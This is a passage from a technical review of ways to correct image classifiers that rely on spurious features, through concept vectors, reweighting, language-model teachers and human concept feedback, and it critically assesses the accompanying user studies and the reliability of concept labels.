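| RR-ClArC | 75.8 / 74.1 | 77.2 / 67.9 | 69.6 / 65.8 | 93.8 / 81.8 |

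RR-ClArC did best on every fault. It beat masks by 25 points on brightness, which no mask can isolate, but by about one point on collars, which have a clear outline. The collar masks came from tracing the concept vector back to the pixels, so in that case both methods used much the same information. RR-ClArC also slowed training less, adding about 20% to one network's training time, compared with 73% for masks.

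Dreyer and colleagues also report that TCAV scores for the artefacts usually moved towards 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect. This is weak evidence by itself, because the training penalises the same gradient that TCAV uses. The accuracy on biased pictures is more convincing, but it is an average over the classes rather than worst-group accuracy, so it could hide a class on which the model does badly.

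### Reweighting and adding data by concept

Another way to correct a model is to change how much each training picture counts, without changing the network's design or loss. Someone labels the concept in every picture, a program splits the data by class and concept, and training then gives each group the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Clarify also reweights groups, but it forms them from a typed phrase.

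The simplest version, subsampling, discards pictures until all groups are as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds this would leave 224 of 4,795 pictures. A less drastic version, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, on the assumption that the network already detects the right features but gives them the wrong weight. Just Train Twice needs no concept labels. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. This relies on those pictures being the ones that contradict the spurious correlation.

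Other approaches edit the pictures. Anders and colleagues describe blending a watermark into pictures from the other classes until it is equally common in every class. This is the image version of A-ClArC, and it works only for features that someone can paste into a picture. They also consider deleting every picture that contains the feature, but object that this throws away whatever else the model could learn from those pictures. In Waterbirds, deleting all the pictures with water would leave only 56 pictures of waterbirds.

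| Method | What the person supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Masks on single pictures | The weights, so that marked pixels matter less |
| Right for the right concept | Rules about named attributes | The weights that lead from attributes to classes |
| P-ClArC | Labels on a sample of pictures | Activations at one layer, for every prediction |
| A-ClArC | The same | The weights, through training on shifted activations |
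| RR-ClArC | The same, and optionally a class | The weights above one layer |
| Group reweighting | A concept label on every picture | How much each training picture counts |

### Collateral damage

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean pictures in several of these tests. In the worst case, one network's accuracy on clean pictures of skin lesions fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. The method removes everything that lies along the vector, whatever it represents. Anders and colleagues had noted that it relies on the "strong assumption" that all other concepts lie at right angles to the unwanted one.

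Suppose the vector for water is (1, 0) and the vector for webbed feet is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. A picture of a duck on grass has activations (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with the webbed-feet vector is 1. If pictures without water average zero along the water vector, P-ClArC changes the duck's activations to (0, 0.8), and the dot product falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correction has removed 36% of a useful feature from a picture with no water in it. The share lost is the square of the cosine similarity, so with a similarity of 0.9 it would be 81%.

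In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) looked for such overlaps in a skin-lesion network. A vector for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. They applied P-ClArC to three networks, removing three artefacts from skin-lesion photographs and ten from pictures of ten classes of artificial birds. They also tried a conditional version, which projects an artefact out only if a detector finds it in the picture and the network predicts a class associated with it. The table shows accuracy on pictures without artefacts.

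| Pictures | Network | No correction | Always corrected | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Birds | VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| Birds | EfficientNet | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions | VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

Removing ten directions left two of the bird networks with accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The conditional version avoids nearly all of this damage, but so would a correction that never switched on. In another test, the networks had learned to give one answer whenever a green box appeared. With the conditional correction, ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the box rose from 12% to 97%. VGG16's stayed at 27.3%, so the correction didn't help it, although it did no damage on clean pictures. When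 the correction does switch on, it can still damage other features of that picture.

A concept that is spurious for one class may be essential for another. Dreyer and colleagues found that removing timestamps with P-ClArC or A-ClArC made networks worse at recognising related classes such as "digital clock". When they used RR-ClArC only for "tench", the other classes kept their accuracy. A person who wants a model to ignore timestamps therefore also has to say for which class.

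Another remedy is to separate the vectors before using them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, trace the overlap to concepts that occur together in the data, such as beards and neckties in CelebA. They fit all the vectors at once and add a penalty for any pair that isn't at right angles. If the rows of $C$ are the vectors, each of length 1, the penalty is

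$$\alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so the penalty is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared cosine similarities, with each pair counted twice. The vectors ended up almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before. But, as with Ramaswamy and colleagues' vectors from two probe datasets, good separation doesn't show that the network uses these directions. Erogullari and colleagues expect a very large $\alpha$ to produce little more than random perpendicular directions.

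A correction can also remove too little, as with the Waterbirds network that kept using the background. A slightly inaccurate vector can remove part of a useful feature while leaving part of the water feature in place.

### A vision-language model as the teacher

The newest methods hand most of the teacher's work to another model. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, ask the human expert only for a short description of how to recognise each class. The rest of the procedure is automatic:

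1. It selects the training pictures on which the classifier is most confident, since a network that has found a shortcut tends to be very sure of itself.
2. It computes a saliency map for each picture and divides the picture into a few regions according to where the map is bright.
3. GPT-4o receives the picture, the regions and the class description. It explains for each region whether it is relevant to the class.
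4. A second prompt turns each explanation into a yes or no.
5. The rejected regions become a mask, and training continues with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

The person writes about classes in words, but the classifier receives pixel masks, so the method can't correct a fault that fills the picture. The method also depends on the saliency map to outline the fault. When the researchers replaced their regions with regions that followed object outlines, the tag and the knee often fell in the same region, and the correction helped less.

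They tried it on two medical tasks. In one, half of the healthy knee X-rays in the training set carried a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. In the other, coloured bandages appeared in half of the photographs of benign skin lesions but in only ten of the 1,800 photographs of malignant ones. On both tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy. None of the three reweighting methods did so on both.

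Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays by even more, but greatly lowered overall accuracy. The drop makes sense, because equal groups would leave roughly 50 of the 1,000 X-rays. On the skin lesions, they would leave 40 of 3,600 photographs. Subsampling also requires knowing which training pictures contain the tag or the bandage, while the new method doesn't.

Koebler and colleagues compared three language models as teachers on the knee images. The second column shows the share of rejected regions that contained part of the tag.

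| Teacher | Correct rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better teachers gave better corrections, and since all three models are now old, current ones should have little trouble with this task. But a hospital tag is among the easiest spurious features to spot. GPT-4o couldn't judge which parts of a knee matter and rejected only the region with the tag. It could presumably have done that without an expert's description. On the skin photographs, it rejected everything except the lesion. This works because the lesion is obvious, and it also removes shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned.

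Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images reviewed the results. They agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases, and in 86% they thought the corrected classifier's saliency maps matched their expectations better. The participants only checked the automatic teacher's output; they didn't write the class descriptions, and nobody trained a classifier on their answers.

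### What simulated feedback leaves untested

The simulated teachers in these experiments know the fault in advance. The researchers planted most of the faults themselves, so the tests skip the step in which a real user would have to notice the tag or the grey cube and recognise it as a problem.

Simulated feedback can also include answers that people couldn't give. The message hidden in the skin photographs is almost invisible, so no dermatologist could have sorted the pictures by whether they contained it. Bareeva and colleagues computed their vectors from pairs of pictures that were identical except for the artefact. For the green box, such vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the actual change in the activations, compared with 0.56 for vectors from ordinary pictures. Users normally have only ordinary pictures, so their corrections would probably be less precise.

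Simulated labels rarely contain mistakes. The result for GPT-4o-mini suggests that mask training can tolerate many mistakes, since the worst group still improved even though more than half of the model's rejections missed the tag. A person's mistakes may do more harm if they are consistent. If someone overlooks every pale bandage, the network could go on using pale bandages.

The experiments also did not measure how much effort the feedback takes. Stammer and colleagues supplied outlines for 9,000 training scenes in one condition and rules for three classes in the other. The rules look like much less work, but no one timed a person producing either, and no experiment compared the two kinds of feedback when a person spent the same amount of time on each. The results show that a network can learn from correct concept feedback, sometimes where masks fail. They are no evidence that people find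 such feedback easier to give or give it more reliably.

Even a description of a class may be hard to get, because experts can't always name what they recognise. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments the descriptions were ready before training began.

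## Experiments in which people give concept feedback

Far fewer experiments have people give the feedback. In those that do, participants have described a classifier's mistakes in a phrase, deleted concepts from a list, or moved sliders to correct the concept values for a single case.

### Describing mistakes in a phrase

Clarify, the system from Lee and colleagues, starts with an image classifier that someone has already trained. The user works on one class at a time. The screen shows held-out images of that class, with those the model got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The correction then takes four steps:

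1. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For waterbirds mistaken for landbirds, "forest" would be a good answer.
2. CLIP and a threshold separate the images that match the phrase from those that don't.
3. The interface shows this split with an error score, and the user can try other phrases.
4. The program splits the training images of that class in the same way, into $D_{>}$ and $D_{\le}$, and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise the larger of the two average losses:

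$$\max\bigl(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\le})\bigr)$$

If the model does badly on waterbirds in forests, the loss on that half is larger, so training concentrates on it until the two losses are about equal. The error score in step 3 is $2(A - 0.5)$, where $A$ is how accurately the phrase separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones, with both kinds weighted equally. If "forest" matches 80% of the misclassified images and 10% of the correctly classified ones, $A$ is 85% and the score is 0.7.

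The phrase only describes where the model fails. The user doesn't have to say what the model should look at, or even that forests are irrelevant.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online, all native English speakers with some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. After a short tutorial, each person described the mistakes in the class with the most errors in two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare in the dataset. Participants took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table compares the retrained classifiers with others built on the same version of CLIP.

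| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group label for every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

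On Waterbirds, the typical participant's feedback raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points and lowered average accuracy by about 12. Group labels gave better results on both measures, but the best participant's feedback did better than group labels on both. On CelebA, the improvement over ordinary training was 53 points, but equal class weights achieve 35 of those points without any feedback.

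The Waterbirds gain may also be smaller with better models. With a larger version of CLIP, ordinary training reached 79.5% accuracy on the worst group, and a phrase written by one of the researchers raised this only to 81.8%.

### Whose phrase, and which one

Each participant tried several phrases. Lee and colleagues retrained a classifier on every phrase, then kept each person's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user couldn't choose this way without images labelled by group, and Clarify is meant to make those labels unnecessary. The user would have to rely on the error score, which is often highest for a different phrase. On CelebA, the phrases with the highest error scores mostly referred to men or darker shades of blond, while those with the best worst-group accuracy included "buns", "glasses" and "white backgrounds".

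The reported figures are therefore an upper bound on what these users would have achieved by themselves. Even so, results on Waterbirds varied between participants with a standard deviation of 9 points, so perhaps a quarter of participants got worse results than ordinary training. The improvement is statistically significant on both datasets, but the test uses the same selected phrases.

Much of the gain on CelebA may come from putting more weight on difficult blond images, whatever the phrase. Sex is the known spurious feature, yet only seven of the 26 best phrases mention men or women, and one person's best phrase was "smiles". Even so, results varied little between participants. Retraining with random phrases would have shown how much of the gain comes from the weighting alone.

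Lee and colleagues also count some of the phrases as discoveries, because participants noticed that the classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair. These may be real weaknesses, but hair of an in-between shade is hard to label, whereas a forest behind a duck is irrelevant to the label.

The evidence on speed is indirect. Lee and colleagues compare their 2.7 minutes with times from another group's earlier study, in which people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully and 10.2 minutes to label 100 handwritten Japanese characters. At the pace for digits, labelling the background of every Waterbirds training image would take about three and a half hours, so a phrase is surely quicker than a full set of labels. But 2.7 minutes would be enough to label about 60 images. Nobody has tested whether labelling the backgrounds of 60 images the model got wrong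 would help as much as a phrase.

### Is it easier to name a fault?

Lee and colleagues designed Clarify around the idea that people find it easier to say what a model gets wrong than what it should look for. They argue that people's knowledge of how to recognise things is largely tacit and so hard to put into words. They add that a model that already works well has only a few faults to name, while a full list of the features it should use would be very long.

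The argument that naming faults is easier than describing desired features is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it because no participant had to do the latter. The interface also makes naming faults easier by reducing it to spotting a difference between two sets of pictures. Even so, it wasn't always easy. Some people only repeated the class, with phrases such as "birds", and others found only visually obvious faults. One commented that "finding that weakness was hard".

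A fault also has to produce visible mistakes. If nearly all the waterbirds in the held-out images were on water, as in the training set, the user would see very few errors and might find no pattern in them.

### New faults in ImageNet

Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to see whether it could find unknown faults. They excluded classes on which the model was almost always right or wrong, then used automatic captions to choose 100 promising classes and suggest keywords for each. They found 31 faults. For example, the model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

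An automatic method for finding such faults did worse. Its keywords often described the class itself, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The model was already 45.2% accurate on the images picked out by the method's top keywords, and retraining on those keywords lowered that accuracy slightly. Human judgement therefore seems to help, although the people in this experiment had built the tool and started from automatic suggestions.

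Some of the 31 faults involve backgrounds, such as ponds for terrapins and sand for sidewinder snakes, much like the water in Waterbirds. Others involve varieties of the object, such as tea cups among cups and black minivans among minivans. A user could reasonably want the model to do better on these varieties, but they aren't evidence that it relies on something irrelevant.

### Deleting concepts from a list

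Post-hoc bottlenecks allow a more direct correction. Their last step is a weighted sum of concept scores, so a user can remove a concept from the prediction by setting its weight to zero. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to do this for nine models. Each model had learned one class from biased pictures. In one case, every training picture of a keyboard included a cat, but no test picture of a keyboard did.

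Participants saw the task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which concepts to delete. Nobody told them about the bias, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished. They deleted an average of 3.65 concepts per model, in about 34 seconds. Every participant improved the average accuracy across the nine models, though only eight participants improved every model.

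Two years later, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the study in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their users took nearly the same time, 36.6 seconds per model, but made the models worse.

| Concepts deleted | Accuracy, original study | Accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Chosen at random | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Chosen by users | 71.9% | 73.3% |
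| Chosen by a program that could see the test results | 74.0% | 74.7% |

In the original study, the users came close to the program's choices, which suggests that common sense is enough to recognise a cat as irrelevant to a keyboard. In the repeat, even the program's choices lowered accuracy, so poor judgement by the users can't be the main reason for the drop. The models in the repeat were already far more accurate and may hardly have used the misleading concepts. In a separate test without users, Midavaine and colleagues deleted concepts they knew to be spurious, and accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points. They report that the original work lacked code and details, which might explain why their models behaved so differently.

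The original result covers accuracy only on the affected class, so it doesn't show whether the deletions reduced accuracy on the other classes.

### The same feedback, used differently

Deletion can fail even when the user picks the right concepts, because the remaining concepts may carry the same information. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, had six people mark spurious concepts in several models and then used the same marks in different ways. Their own method, CBDebug, turns the marks back into information about single images:

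1. It scores every training image on each marked concept, such as "lake".
2. It trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs in which it has shuffled the labels.
3. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that an image's pair is a shuffled one, the image gets the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

4. It blends pictures of the marked concepts into some of the images with low weights, then retrains the model.

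A waterbird with a low score for "lake" is rare in the real data but common after shuffling. If its $\eta$ is 0.8, it gets a weight of 4, while an ordinary waterbird on a lake, with an $\eta$ of 0.4, gets about 0.67. With these weights, the marked concepts should no longer predict the label.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a post-hoc bottleneck and for PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are prototypes taken from training photographs.

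| Use of the marks | Post-hoc bottleneck | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Delete the marked concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Delete them, then train as usual | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

The last three rows use the same human answers, so the differences between them come from the procedure. Deletion alone nearly halved the bottleneck's worst-group accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the bottleneck lost more accuracy than PIP-Net because it had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with PIP-Net's 100 to 200, and had neglected the useful ones. Ordinary retraining brought back the same shortcut through other concepts. The bottleneck's five main concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake" before correction, and "beach" and "water" after deletion and ordinary retraining.

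CBDebug's gain on the bottleneck is large but varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points over the six sessions. When a language model marked the concepts instead of people, CBDebug reached 58.3%. The difference from the result with people is well within that variation, but it provides no evidence that marking such a list needs a person. Recognising that a harbour isn't part of a bird takes no expertise, and a language model can do it too. Experts might matter more for medical concepts, where the irrelevant ones are harder to spot.

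### Doctors and card players

The feedback in Clarify and the deletion studies changes a model permanently, whereas an intervention in a concept bottleneck corrects one case at a time. In Koh and colleagues' tests, an oracle supplied these corrections. Furby et al. ran two experiments in which people supplied them, and measured how well the person and the model performed together.

In the first experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether the lesion was a melanoma or a harmless growth. They also saw the diagnoses of a concept bottleneck model, which were right for seven of the ten photographs. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could move a slider for any concept and watch the diagnosis update. Half of the doctors also had saliency maps.

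Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, on 32 of the 120 photographs. Their own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the doctors who didn't use the sliders. Doctors with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time and those without 75.0%, but with six people in each group the difference could easily be chance. The doctors with maps made only 11 of the 93 slider changes, and Furby et al. think they may have learned enough about the model from the maps.

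In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, with a model suggesting moves in 14 of the games. The concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Of the two models used, one was nearly always right, and the other made more mistakes because it had trained on cards whose aces and sevens looked different. The table shows how often the players chose the best move according to a strategy guide.

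| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts as well | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts helped players more than seeing the suggested move alone. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but only on a one-tailed test, which checks for improvement and not for harm. A two-tailed test would give about 0.084. With about 13 players for each model and type of explanation, and several other tests in the same paper, the evidence is encouraging but weak.

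Corrections didn't significantly raise accuracy. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders to correct concepts did better than those who had sliders but didn't use them. But only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them. Because players chose whether to use them, the more attentive players may both correct more concepts and play better. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts but had no sliders did best.

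Furby et al. counted a slider change as an attempted correction if someone moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. By that rule, only about half of the doctors' changes and a third of the players' were attempted corrections. People made most of the others to see how the model would react. The players seemed to know where corrections were needed. Over time they left correct concepts alone more often, but they kept making about two changes per move where the model had a concept wrong.

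### Why correct concepts didn't bring correct answers

The doctors' changes often made the concept values more accurate, as did players' changes to the inaccurate blackjack model. But the models' answers usually didn't improve, except with that blackjack model. On the 32 photographs where doctors moved sliders, the model's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's 65.6% of the time both before and after the changes.

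Furby et al. suggest that people and models give concepts different weights. Suppose a doctor relies mainly on "scale", but the model's head gives it a weight of 0.1 and gives "plaque" a weight of 2. Correcting "scale" from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.1, so the diagnosis stays the same even though the model's description of the lesion has improved. Consistent with this, only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's answer.

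These numbers also fit other explanations. Some changes were small or soon reversed. The skin model could also have had leakage, like the bottlenecks in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot tasks. Their test with rounded concept predictions would have helped distinguish leakage from a difference in weights.

In blackjack, the player's total and the dealer's card largely determine the recommended move, so an accurate model whose weights differ from a player's probably follows the guide better than the player does. Aligning the model with the player would make it worse. With skin lesions, the doctor may well have the better weights, but a correction to a single photograph can't convey them to the model.

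Furby et al. also used agreement between person and model as a measure of trust. In the 88 cases where doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. Furby et al. see this as a sign of too much trust, because the model was right on only seven of the ten pictures. In the 32 cases where doctors made changes, they agreed with the model's first answer only 65.6% of the time. But people are more likely to use a slider when they already disagree with the model, so the lower agreement doesn't show that sliders correct excessive trust.

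### When the user is the authority

Concept feedback has worked better where the person can't be wrong about the concept, such as their own interests. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that recommends documents through a readable profile of the user's interests, much as a bottleneck predicts through concepts. According to Furby et al., users' edits to the profile improved recommendation quality by 20% to 47%.

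The recommender result is good evidence that people can use concepts to say what they want, but weaker evidence about whether they can find a fault in a classifier. Someone who removes "fair classifiers" from a list of their own interests is right by definition, and the recommender ranks documents by that list. A dermatologist who corrects "plaque" can be mistaken, and the model may ignore the correction.

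Later work has tried to ask users for fewer edits and to use editable profiles in larger systems. Mysore and colleagues (2025) describe a recommender that combines the editable profile with a stronger model and asks for edits only when the stronger model is likely to do badly. *CLEAR* (2026) adds editable interests to a recommender already in use. It uses randomised tests to check whether adding an interest leads to matching recommendations. An editable profile doesn't guarantee this if other parts of the system choose the candidates.

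### Feedback without concepts

None of these experiments compares concept feedback with other kinds, but two others show how people fare with feedback that involves no named concepts.

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues let people choose which parts of a bird photograph a classifier should use, by selecting squares in a seven-by-seven grid. After each choice, people saw the new prediction with matching training pictures. Finally, they accepted or rejected the classifier's original answer, which was wrong half the time. Eighteen people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 of these decisions.

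Participants were right 73.57% of the time when they could choose regions and 72.68% when they saw only a fixed explanation (Furby et al. give the two figures the other way round). The difference isn't significant. In both conditions, people rejected only about 60% of the wrong answers. Choosing regions seemed to help most when it changed the classifier's answer to the right species. People then rejected the original answer 65% of the time, compared with 53% when the wrong answer didn't change.

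Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were usually large and central, so the classifier was often looking in the right place already. Each choice also affected only one photograph and never changed the model. The result is therefore closer to Furby et al.'s than to Clarify's. Correcting a single image did little to help people's own decisions in either Nguyen et al.'s study or Furby et al.'s. This result should not count against using pixel-level feedback in training.

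*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a teacher's feedback to change the model. The method alters a training picture until the classifier changes its answer, then asks the teacher whether the true class has changed too. Suppose the classifier switches from "waterbird" to "landbird" when the water turns into forest. The teacher sees that the bird is the same, so the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The teacher has to know the classes but doesn't need to name the fault or even notice it.

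Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on artificial pictures of a square against a background, for one round of corrections. The brightness of the square determined the class, and the brightness of the background was a misleading clue. The teacher's answers improved the classifier, though less than an oracle's did. Random answers reduced its accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgement and not just from more pictures.

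The method's main results, on five datasets, all come from tests in which an oracle, not a person, gave the feedback. On the squares, the method reached 94.5% accuracy, averaged over the four groups, against 78.6% for two methods that correct a network along a concept vector, even though those two had perfect group labels. On tissue images from different hospitals, one of the two did slightly better than the oracle-guided method. Most of these tests used 1,000 training pictures, and a person replacing the oracle would have to judge an altered version of each one in every round. Bender and colleagues call human feedback impractical when it requires thousands of images.

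## How reliably and how quickly people label concepts

Whether people can label thousands of images depends on how long each label takes and how often the label is right. Few of the experiments on correcting models measured either. Clarify's users took 2.7 minutes per dataset, but we can't tell from that time whether two users would have typed the same phrase.

### Agreement, accuracy, calibration and time

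Agreement is how often two people give the same label. Accuracy is how often the label is right, so measuring it requires a more reliable source than the labels. People are well calibrated if they are right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Two people who both mistake long toes for webbing agree but are wrong, and an annotator who guesses can be quick but inaccurate.

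For rare concepts, the raw percentage of agreement is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected if each person's answers were assigned to images at random. Suppose two annotators each mark "webbed feet" in 5% of images and give the same answer for 90% of them. By chance, both would say yes to 0.25% of the images and no to 90.25%, so $p_c$ is 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. These two annotators never mark the same image. If they agreed on 95% of images, kappa would be 0.47. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

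### Photograph labels and species labels on CUB

Only one worker described each photograph in CUB, so nobody can calculate how well the workers agreed. Koh and colleagues made the usual labels by majority vote, giving every photograph of a species the same set and leaving out attributes that too few species had. Voting removes many random errors, but also real differences between photographs of the same species.

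In Saralajew and colleagues' October 2026 audit, keeping only the answers that workers gave the highest certainty rating raises agreement between the two sets of labels from 82% to just 84%, while discarding about 45% of the pairs. Doubtful answers therefore aren't the main cause of the mismatch. The audit doesn't report a kappa, but if a fifth of the species labels were positive, 82% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5.

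Hidden body parts explain some of the conflicts, and agreement is lowest for attributes that are often out of sight, such as tail shape. But in 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute that is absent from the species label. Voting produces such conflicts whenever only a minority of a species' photographs show an attribute, as can happen when males and females differ. Workers' mistakes can produce them too, including mistakes about hidden parts, since some workers described the body and tail of a bird when only its head was in the picture.

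A model whose outputs exactly matched the workers' labels would score about 82% on the usual benchmark. Bottleneck models score about 95%, which they can reach only by predicting what is typical of the species.

### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' answers, without the photographs, to test how well the attributes alone identify a species. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while ordinary bottlenecks exceed 70%. A network could beat 37.5% using only the attributes, because the workers' answers contain mistakes and a network can detect gradations that a yes or no leaves out, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap of 30 or so points.

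The researchers trained networks that calculate each concept score from a small square patch of the picture, then predicted the species from those scores alone. Most of the scores seem to come from parts of the picture away from the attribute.

| What each concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
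| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The networks also differ in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole drop. Training the 33-pixel network to predict both concepts and species raised its species accuracy to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy to 70.6%.

Concept embedding models also get some of their accuracy from the vectors behind their concept values. One such model identified 76.9% of species, while a classifier given only its concept values identified 69.7%. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's value fell by only 0.034 on average, so a reader of the concept values would have had little to explain the change.

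Replacing the workers' noisier labels with species labels made the labels easier to predict but weakened their connection to the picture. With species labels, the 33-pixel network's response peaked close to the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. With the workers' own labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is usually enough to identify the species, and the species determines all the species labels, including those for the body.

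### Asking people how sure they are

An annotator who can't see a bird's back can't give a good yes-or-no answer about the back's colour. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people give probabilities instead. They recruited 89 online workers, who each answered all 28 questions about two CUB photographs, for 4,984 answers in total. For each question, the worker picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was.

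The researchers measured calibration by sorting the stated probabilities into groups and comparing each group's average with the share that turned out to be right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ probabilities. If someone gives 90% to ten attributes and six are present, that group's gap is 0.3.

Most workers did reasonably well and a few did very badly. The average overstates how well they did because it includes many rare options, such as "purple", that workers correctly gave 0%. Workers tended to underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones, often by rounding them to 0% or 100%. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by ignoring the less likely options.

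Some of the measured error may not be the workers' fault. The researchers scored workers against the average of CUB's original answers for the species, so a worker who was rightly unsure about a hidden leg could score lower. The photographs were also unusually hard, since the researchers' models had got about half of them wrong.

Using these answers as interventions corrected some of the models' wrong predictions but made some correct ones wrong. Mistaken answers can cause this, but so can honest expressions of uncertainty, because a model trained only on labels given with certainty has rarely, if ever, received a 50% from a person, and its head may respond badly to one. CUB's original workers could say they were "probably" right, and when Collins and colleagues tried different numbers for "probably", accuracy sometimes changed dramatically. Training on uncertain labels reduced the harm but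 didn't remove it. People also take substantially longer to give probabilities than plain labels.

### What wrong labels cost

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured how wrong labels affect accuracy by flipping each of CUB's concept labels with a fixed probability before training. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after an oracle corrects every concept |
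|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Randomly flipped labels do particular damage to rare concepts. Suppose 5% of images show a concept. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 4.5% of all images have a correct "yes" and 9.5% have a false "yes", so about two thirds of the positive labels are wrong. If 40% are flipped, 93% of the positive labels are wrong.

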